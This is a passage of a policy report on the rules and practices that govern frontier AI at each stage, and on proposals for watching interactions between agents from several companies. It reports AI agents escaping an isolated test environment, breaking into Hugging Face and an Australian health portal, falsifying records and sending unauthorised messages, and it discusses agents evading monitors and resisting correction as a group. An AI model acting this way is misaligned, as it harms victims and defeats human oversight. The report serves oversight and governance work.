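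2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. That promise covers the result of the Hugging Face incident, regardless of how many agents caused it. However, the accord is only two pages long and creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

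### Before internal use

SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that applies to models before release. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

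Three months between summaries is long compared with the recorded incidents. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorised messages in late May 2026, and the company learned of the break-in less than eight weeks later. The whole sequence could have fallen between two summaries. The summaries also cover only what the developer has assessed, so a developer that never considered messages between agents would have nothing to send about them.

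OpenAI interprets its duties fairly narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. The framework applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from models getting around oversight. It is unclear whether this includes agents that escape an isolated test environment and then attack another company. Nobody was monitoring the Hugging Face agents' reasoning, so in that respect they had little oversight to get around.

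The AI Act is weaker at this stage because its duties mainly concern models placed on the European market. A recital, or explanatory passage, at the start of the Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Most of the Act's duties may therefore not apply to an internal research model that a company never intends to release, like the main model in the Hugging Face incident. The exclusion is harder to defend once such a model has broken into someone else's computers, but by then it is too late to check the model before internal use.

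OpenAI has promised more than either law requires. It now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review includes alignment tests and plans for close monitoring of the model's behaviour. It comes at about the right time to find problems among agents that work together inside the company, but whether it would find them depends on whether the tests include groups of agents, which OpenAI is free to decide.

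A separate OpenAI policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, bases its requirements on a model's measured capability. If a model reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field, OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it requires them during development too, even if it has no plans to release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

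That rating came about seven weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had rated none of the models involved as Critical when their agents broke into another company. The ratings may have been correct, but the trigger applies to one model at a time, and a group may be able to do something dangerous before any of its members reaches the threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, so the incident helped prompt a change that the capability threshold had not.

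Outsiders have begun to see models earlier as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire evaluate the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure area on OpenAI's premises, under rules the company has set for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. An assessor inside the company can look at how agents share software, which a tester with access only to a finished model cannot. No law requires OpenAI to continue the arrangement.

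### Before release

US federal policy concentrates on the weeks before release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order creates the following process:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
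3. Developers can choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developers together select those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the third step's 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press reports often count them back from public release. If those partners receive a model two weeks before the public does, the government may have it up to 44 days before public release. The period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could also offer much less.

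The website Tech Jacks Solutions describes the 90-day review in an earlier draft of the order as mandatory. It also mentions reports, which the White House has not confirmed, that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted 14 days. The final order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence, permit or approval before release.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a voluntary process could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find problems.

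Federal testing predates this order. A government institute already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May, the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order mainly adds the classified threshold and the NSA's role.

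The White House confirmed on August 3, two days after the deadline, that the voluntary framework was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. The administration planned to show the details only to participants, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published them on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

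Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

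Testing so late leaves less time to fix problems, but testing sooner can miss last-minute changes. An earlier test followed by a shorter final check would avoid much of this tradeoff.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes two main criticisms of the order. First, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch mistakes. Second, the order contains no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to the strongest models is valuable. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that a civilian standards agency publish the criteria for partners.

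Both changes seem useful, and neither requires the government to reveal its benchmark. But these research centres depend for much of their work on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of AI developers. An outside assessor would also use some of the 30 days unless it did most of its work on the benchmark beforehand.

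The public cannot tell whether the classified benchmark tests groups of agents. If it does, the government could detect some dangerous coordination before release. A benchmark for hacking would still miss price-fixing, influence operations and failures that arise when agents from different companies do ordinary work together.

The EU addresses interaction more directly. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market.

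The Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, its tendency to fail to coordinate or come into conflict with them, and its interactions with other models and systems in general. These are close to the three categories that Hammond and colleagues proposed: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Signatories must consider such sources when they identify a model's risks.

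However, signatories do not have to test every source of risk they consider. They always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They consider interaction mainly as a possible contributor to these or to another risk they identify. A developer that concludes interaction is unimportant for its model does not have to test several agents together.

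The Code also calls for developers to run lighter tests at "trigger points" during a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools and access a model has. A developer could set one for the first time it lets a model exchange messages with other agents, but the Code doesn't require this.

SB 53 requires less before release. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. If nobody tested groups of agents, readers can learn that from the report, but the state cannot block the release for that reason.

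Developers can stop a release themselves. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays to models twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns on OpenAI's governance. Two requests are little evidence of how the committee would respond to a risk that no test measures.

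### After release

The EU's duties continue for as long as a model is on the market. Under the Code, developers monitor how their models perform in use and update their risk reports when circumstances change. They must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 2.8-fold between reports six months apart. By then, an unchanged model may be working alongside much more capable agents.

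Responsibility for these combinations often falls on the companies that deploy agents, but the EU's rules for those companies take effect later. The AI Act requires companies that use "high-risk" systems, for example in hiring or lending, to monitor them and keep people in charge. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the binding duties on general-purpose models fall mainly on developers, who may not know which other agents their customers' agents interact with.

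Although its framework is voluntary, the US government has shown it can act after a model's release. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. At the end of the month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved some of those partners individually.

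These interventions make the word "voluntary" less reassuring to companies. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that developers have no real room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its standards for judging models and its reasons for restricting Anthropic. Being able to act quickly helps a government respond to unfamiliar dangers, but developers can't prepare for an intervention if nobody has published what triggers it.

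The framework does not apply this pressure to open-weight models. It says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. US officials have considered other measures against these models, including trade restrictions and liability for companies that host them.

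The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but it does not exempt models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe therefore has to evaluate it and report serious incidents.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. The September accord also includes an outside auditor, but it is not legally binding. An audit can establish whether a company follows its safety procedures, but it will reveal a danger from interacting agents only if those procedures cover that danger or the auditor goes beyond them.

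### After an incident

Deadlines for reporting incidents differ widely. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

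All of these periods start when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after the damage. OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, and OpenAI linked them to the intrusion on July 20. If the incident had met each definition and every rule had been in force, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Days since agents first ran code at Hugging Face |
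|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 23 | 12 |
| EU Code of Practice, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 25 | 14 |
| SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 | 24 |

The slow discovery added a delay of nine days, three times as long as New York allows for a report. Better monitoring would therefore have saved more time than replacing the EU's deadline with New York's.

It is also debatable whether the incident met California's definition. Most of the categories in SB 53 require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exclusion for tests may not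 apply.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which could help with incidents a developer misses. Outside researchers found many of the public websites where OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages, so public reports could matter for activity spread across the internet, where each developer sees only its own agents. But an exchange of answers on a chemistry wiki would fall far below the legal definition of a critical safety incident.

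A report to a state government does not necessarily reach the victim. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health-data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). California's 15-day and New York's 72-hour reporting deadlines do not apply to telling a foreign government that AI agents have entered its systems.

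The main federal response to deliberate misuse is prosecution. Executive Order 14409 creates no new crime, but it directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. The main federal computer-crime law generally requires a person to act knowingly or intentionally, so it fits someone who runs a swarm of agents to commit crimes much better than a developer whose agents attacked another company without being told to.

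### Proposals for international rules

None of the current international proposals has a binding trigger. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

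The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Shared incident alerts would probably help most with overseeing interacting agents, because one developer's records may show only one side of an exchange.

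### How the triggers compare

The table puts the rules and practices in the order in which they start to apply.

| Stage | Rule or practice | Trigger | Binding? | Would it notice harm that arises only from interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | EU AI Act, notification | More than 10^25 training operations | Yes | No |
| Training | September accord | Training or deploying a frontier model | No | Possibly, if agents enter outside systems |
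| Training | OpenAI's automatic stop | A model reaches the internet | No | Only if the agents get online |
| Internal use | SB 53, risk assessments | Extensive internal use by a developer with revenue above $500 million | Yes | Only if the developer looks for it |
| Internal use | OpenAI's staged review | Move from research to staff use | No | Possibly, if the tests include groups |
| Before release | Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified hacking benchmark | No | Unknown |
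| Before release | EU Code of Practice, risk report | Placing a model with systemic risk on the market | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Partly, as a source of risk to consider |
| After release | SB 315, outside audits | Every year from 2028, for large developers | Yes | Only if the audit covers it |
| After an incident | SB 53, incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | Yes, within 15 days | Only if the harm is severe enough or a model deceives its developer |
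| After an incident | RAISE Act, incident report | A critical safety incident, from January 2027 | Yes, within 72 hours | Only if the incident meets the legal definition |

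## How can activity between AI systems be watched?

Most current rules give each developer duties for its own models. When agents from several companies cause harm together, each company may follow the rules and still hold only part of the evidence, which looks harmless on its own. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the evidence. A single firm can start on some of them today, while others need shared infrastructure that nobody has built. Many of the proposals would also involve collecting information about people who have done nothing wrong.

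### A fraud that uses three providers

A fraudster could bill small companies for services they never received, using agents rented from three providers. One agent would gather public information about the companies, another would write payment reminders, and a third would answer questions about the bills. If 400 companies in several countries each paid $5,000, the fraudster would take $2 million.

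| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the research agent | A customer who looks up companies | Why the customer wants the information |
| Provider of the writing agent | A customer who sends payment reminders | Whether anyone owes the money |
| Provider of the answering agent | A customer who handles billing questions | The customer's accounts with the other two providers |
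| A victim | The bill, the messages and the payment | Whether an AI wrote the messages, who runs it and who else has paid |
| A regulator | Complaints from victims who noticed and reported the fraud | Which providers to ask for records |

Providers see what goes into and out of their models, while outsiders see what the agents do. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this split an "observability gap". This gap slowed the response to the Hugging Face attack, where nobody knew whose agents were responsible until the two companies' investigations connected.

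Human criminals leave scattered evidence too, and investigators can usually follow bank and platform records from one company to the next. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual cases, but they worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can reconstruct them.

The gap can exist even inside one company. Anderson cites research by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent's record separately missed harmful work that someone had split among several agents.

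Even if the three providers pooled everything they know, most of the people they flagged could still be innocent. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is a fraudster, and each provider sees a behaviour that is five times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers. On one provider's evidence, a customer who behaves this way has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a fraudster. If the three behaviours are independent, and the providers can tell that they come from the same customer, together they multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The chance is then about 1 in 81, so about 80 of every 81 people flagged would be innocent.

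Starting from a victim's report works much better. If the report narrows the search to 100 customers, one of whom is the fraudster, a customer who shows the same three signs has about a 56% chance of being the fraudster. That justifies a closer look, without pooling records on the other 9,900 customers.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to narrow the search further. An authorised body, such as the police, places recognisable content where the suspect agent will read it. The provider then searches a short period of its logs for that content. In their tests, this nearly always found the right session when the agent's operator was not trying to avoid detection, and it also worked well when the operator was.

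Providers that keep such logs could start accepting these requests soon, without a register of agents, but they would need a secure way to check who is asking. The investigator also has to reach the agent while it is active. In the imagined fraud, a victim's correspondence could lead to the writing and answering agents. The research agent never contacts a victim, so investigators would have to find it through the fraudster's other accounts.

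### Looking beyond the model

None of the three models in this fraud needs a dangerous ability, because the fraudster gets results by combining ordinary ones. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues argued that governance must cover gains in capability that come from outside the model. They suggest adding oversight in four places:

- Companies that build products on top of models would test any product that makes a model much more capable.
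- AI companies would need sound internal arrangements, such as safety committees and ways for staff to report problems. Governments might also require some of them to register.
- Rules for agents would cover what they may access, how they communicate and how others can identify them.
- Cloud companies, which rent out computing, would look for signs of misuse.

They also want developers to retest released models when someone finds a new way to increase their capabilities. Developers can already do this by following public research and benchmarks.

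Cloud monitoring would take longer. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, scan some activity for dangerous content or look for unusual computing use. Goemans and colleagues think these methods work best together. A content alert combined with a sudden jump in computing might justify inspecting a few logs, unless the customer's known business explains both. But they acknowledge that privacy law, contracts and cost may rule much of this out, and nobody has studied its feasibility in depth. Cloud monitoring would probably miss the imagined fraud, since writing a few thousand messages takes little computing.

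They discuss two objections to their wider plan. Registration or licensing could favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and spreading effort across so many kinds of governance may be premature. They reply that if governments wait until oversight of models has clearly failed, nothing else will be ready. This is a good reason to run trials of cloud monitoring, but a weak reason to make every cloud company adopt it before anyone knows whether it works.

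### Controls in the three settings

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a framework in August 2026 in which the controls depend on who governs the agents. The controls for one setting also apply in the next, where organisations need additional ones.

| Setting | Main controls | Problems left open |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Fixed formats for messages between agents; logs of every step; tests of the whole system; limits on how long agents run | Realistic tests are expensive; firms seldom share data on failures; agents' reasoning may become unreadable |
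| Several organisations share rules | Joint tests; shared identities and signed logs; monitoring across all participants; waiting periods before deals become final | Vendors' standards may be incompatible; methods for joint tests are still in development |
| Open environment | Distrust of unknown agents; few tools for each agent, or dealings only through trusted infrastructure; caps on actions and spending | No trusted issuer of identities; no way to halt agents across platforms; nobody in a position to monitor all the agents |

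An organisation that runs all its own agents can start on the first row immediately. Fixed formats are among the most useful controls. A form with a required field for the departure airport would have prevented the mistaken flight booking, because the booking agent would have had to ask for it.

Human review needs testing as well, because people who approve hundreds of actions a day tend to stop reading them. The framework recommends slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

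In the other two settings, an organisation increasingly depends on other people, though it can still protect itself. To guard against the imagined fraud, a small company could let its accounting agent read bills from strangers but require a person to approve the first payment to any new supplier. The fraudster's agents would then have to deceive a person as well.

### Tests of whole groups

Agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so testers have to put them together and watch them interact. The Australian framework suggests starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions in an isolated environment, then adding more as testers confirm that the controls work. Testers should also cause failures on purpose, for instance by removing one agent or giving another agent contradictory results, and check whether the group recovers.

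The results vary from run to run, so one success means little, and even the 30 or so runs that Srinivasan and colleagues used can miss a rare failure. If a failure happens in one run out of 100, the chance of never seeing it in 30 runs is:

0.99^30 ≈ 74%

It takes about 300 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. At a hypothetical price of $100 a run, testing a single arrangement of agents would cost $30,000. A large developer could easily afford this, but a small one might skip the test. A public body could reduce small developers' disadvantage by providing a shared test environment.

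A company can already test its own agents together, though Anderson found that developers' reports on new models contain very few such tests. Testing agents from several organisations requires somewhere to run them and an agreement about who sees the results. Until those exist, each organisation can build stand-ins for the others' agents, perhaps from copies of its own. These tests are less realistic because copies of one agent may share its blind spots and do not have a competitor's goals.

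Group tests are better at finding accidents than at preventing deliberate misuse. The three providers in the imagined fraud would not know which agents to test together, and each agent would be doing a legitimate kind of work.

### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that even agents trained to behave well need shared systems outside themselves, just as trained drivers need traffic lights and speed cameras. Identifiers are among the most important of these systems.

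An identifier for an agent works somewhat like a car's number plate. Someone verifies the identity of the person or company responsible and then links it to a particular running copy of the agent. The identifier could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it only when the law required, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

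The number of agents can be a poor guide to the number of people behind them. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where only about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts, or nearly 90 each on average. Without identifiers, a reader or another agent could easily mistake one person's agents for agents run by many people.

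In the imagined fraud, a regulator could use identifiers to see that one customer was behind all three agents. This would work less well if the fraudster had stolen an account, as several criminals in Anthropic's misuse cases did. The identifier would then lead to the account's owner, another victim, who could at least shut down the account.

According to the Australian framework, standards for digital credentials are mature, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, helped solve a similar problem for secure web connections by issuing certificates to almost any website. A free issuer for agents would also answer much of the objection about cost to small developers, but nobody has agreed to run or fund one.

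Payment companies have moved faster because they already verify their customers. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognise when an AI agent has made a purchase for a cardholder.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review from April, found no standard for the wider internet that covers the whole process of delegation. It also found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so identifying an agent's owner may not settle who has to pay for any damage it causes. In September, *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) argued that agents already have plenty of identifiers but no worldwide way to verify them. It proposed adding the name of an approved registry to the end of each identifier, so that anyone could check the identifier with that registry.

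Governments could require registration, but existing registers have a different purpose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the EU's register of high-risk AI systems probably leaves out most agents, and that registering a system does not control what it does once it is running. The paper also describes Werbach's proposal for several levels of registration, modelled on company law. Owners who registered their agents would receive legal protections, which would give honest businesses a reason to take part but would appeal less to fraudsters.

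The strongest objection concerns privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment, and that attackers could use identifiers to find valuable targets. Whoever ran the main register would also gain considerable power, since they might learn who uses which agents and could shut people out of business by refusing them identifiers. This danger would be smaller if the register held names but no activity, providers kept the activity logs, and only a legal order could connect the two.

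A certificate can also create false confidence. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the websites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than the websites it had not certified.

A company can already give its own agents identifiers and trace their actions internally. Identifying other parties' agents requires a trusted issuer and wide adoption, because an identifier is of little use to someone who cannot check it. Issuers also need a way to cancel credentials. The usual solution is to make them expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

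### Records shared across organisations

With identifiers in place, organisations could combine their logs after something went wrong. In the Australian framework, each organisation records what its own agents do and adds a digital signature that would expose later changes, including any the organisation made after a dispute began. The signature does not prove that the original record is true.

Shared logs need common identifiers, compatible formats and a contract or platform rule that requires everyone to keep them. Companies can prepare now by keeping complete logs of their own agents. The logs also have to stay readable, but agents trained to communicate efficiently may drift into shorthand that people cannot follow.

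In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. The trial is a useful model for protecting privacy. In the imagined fraud, a similar system might detect that unconnected companies had all started paying the same new supplier. Banks might therefore discover the fraud before any AI provider did.

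Sharing patterns is safer than letting agents decide what to disclose. The Australian framework cites tests in which AI models summarised meetings between several parties. The models leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it.

A single database of everyone's logs would attract thieves and give its owner an unusual view of other companies' business. Leaving each log with the organisation that made it, and searching only after a specific report, avoids most of this problem. But it makes slow harms harder to notice, because someone has to suspect a problem before anyone searches.

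### Threat information and incident reports

Developers can warn one another about an attack without sharing their full records. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers join platforms for exchanging threat information. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

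Warnings are most useful when they contain something the recipient can look for, such as the technical traces missing from Anthropic's account of the GTG-1002 campaign. In the imagined fraud, the first provider to identify the fraudster could share the fake business's name and payment details. The other two could then check their own customers within hours.

Such an exchange can use existing technology, but it needs rules. If one provider wrongly accuses a customer, all three may close that customer's accounts at once, so the customer needs a way to appeal. Small developers also need access to the warnings, because criminals may switch to their systems when the large companies improve their defences.

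Incident reports can provide evidence that no provider has. Chan and colleagues point out that if one company's agent passes harmful code to another's, the first company may never see the damage. When someone runs an agent on their own computer, reports from the people and agents it deals with may be the only evidence.

Suppose 5% of the 400 victims report the imagined fraud. That makes 20 reports, perhaps spread over eight countries, and an office that receives two or three may treat each as an ordinary billing dispute. If the offices use the same categories and compare supplier names, they have a much better chance of recognising that the reports concern one operation.

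Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harm that is already publicly known. Companies keep many near-misses to themselves because disclosure could damage their reputation. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, which has helped the aviation industry learn from mistakes. Governments could open such a channel now with a form and enough staff to read the reports. They would also need to filter out false reports, since AI makes convincing ones easy to produce. Verifying who sent each report would help, but the process would have to protect whistleblowers' anonymity.

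Legal reporting deadlines apply mainly to developers and serious incidents, so they would not bring in most of these smaller reports.

### The power to stop or isolate agents

Detecting a problem has limited value if nobody can intervene. An organisation that runs its own agents should be able to stop them all, including any sub-agents that would otherwise keep running after the main agent shuts down. It needs to test this on the whole group. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that agents that accept correction individually may not accept it as a group.

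Websites could isolate AI agents by giving them a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If a harmful instruction began to spread between agents, a website could close this channel while people continued to use the normal entrance. Websites can build agent channels now, but agents that don't identify themselves could still use the human entrance. Faster service might persuade honest owners to send their agents through the channel.

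Like stock exchanges, platforms shared by several organisations can also slow or pause trading when many agents start behaving in the same way. The Australian framework recommends keeping the thresholds for limits on shared resources secret so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. Secrecy also makes the limits harder for an honest company to challenge, but an independent auditor could check the thresholds without publishing them.

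No one can currently halt agents across many platforms at once. Operators have no shared procedure, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other people's business to stop an outbreak. The Australian framework argues that systems for doing this will be much cheaper to build while open environments for agents are still forming. That is a reason for operators to agree on contacts and procedures soon, but a single worldwide off switch would be dangerous if it were misused or stolen.

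### A proposal for Europe

Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, argue that European rules depend too much on checking AI products before they reach the market. An agent's behaviour can change afterwards as it gains tools or reads new material. They want the organisations that use agents to monitor them in real time, restrict what they can access, log their actions and suspend them if their behaviour changes.

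Csernatoni and Pawlak also propose shared channels for reporting strange behaviour by agents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would lead the work with national incident-response teams and the industry groups that already share security information. Because these bodies exist, reporting could start fairly quickly. Binding monitoring requirements would need new standards and probably legislation. They expect even the draft Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission presented in June, to take years.

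Hospitals, local governments and small utilities would find real-time monitoring hardest, and Csernatoni and Pawlak say these institutions need targeted support as well as rules. Europe also relies heavily on American models, so some of the most useful records would remain with companies outside the EU. European organisations can reduce this dependence by keeping their own logs of what their agents do.

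The proposal also covers attackers who would never agree to monitoring. Large operations usually need computing, hosting and payment services, and governments could require the companies that provide them to detect suspicious use and cut off hostile customers. This requirement needs a clear legal basis, since an innocent business cut off by mistake could be left unable to operate.

Open-weight models weaken many of these measures, but some people who use them still rent access from a hosting company. Chocron and colleagues note that such a company can keep logs and link them to a customer, just as the developer of a closed model can. These logs don't cover people who run models on their own machines. If the imagined fraudster ran all three agents this way, no provider would have logs to search or an account to suspend. Investigators would have to begin with the victims' messages and the bank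 account that received the money.
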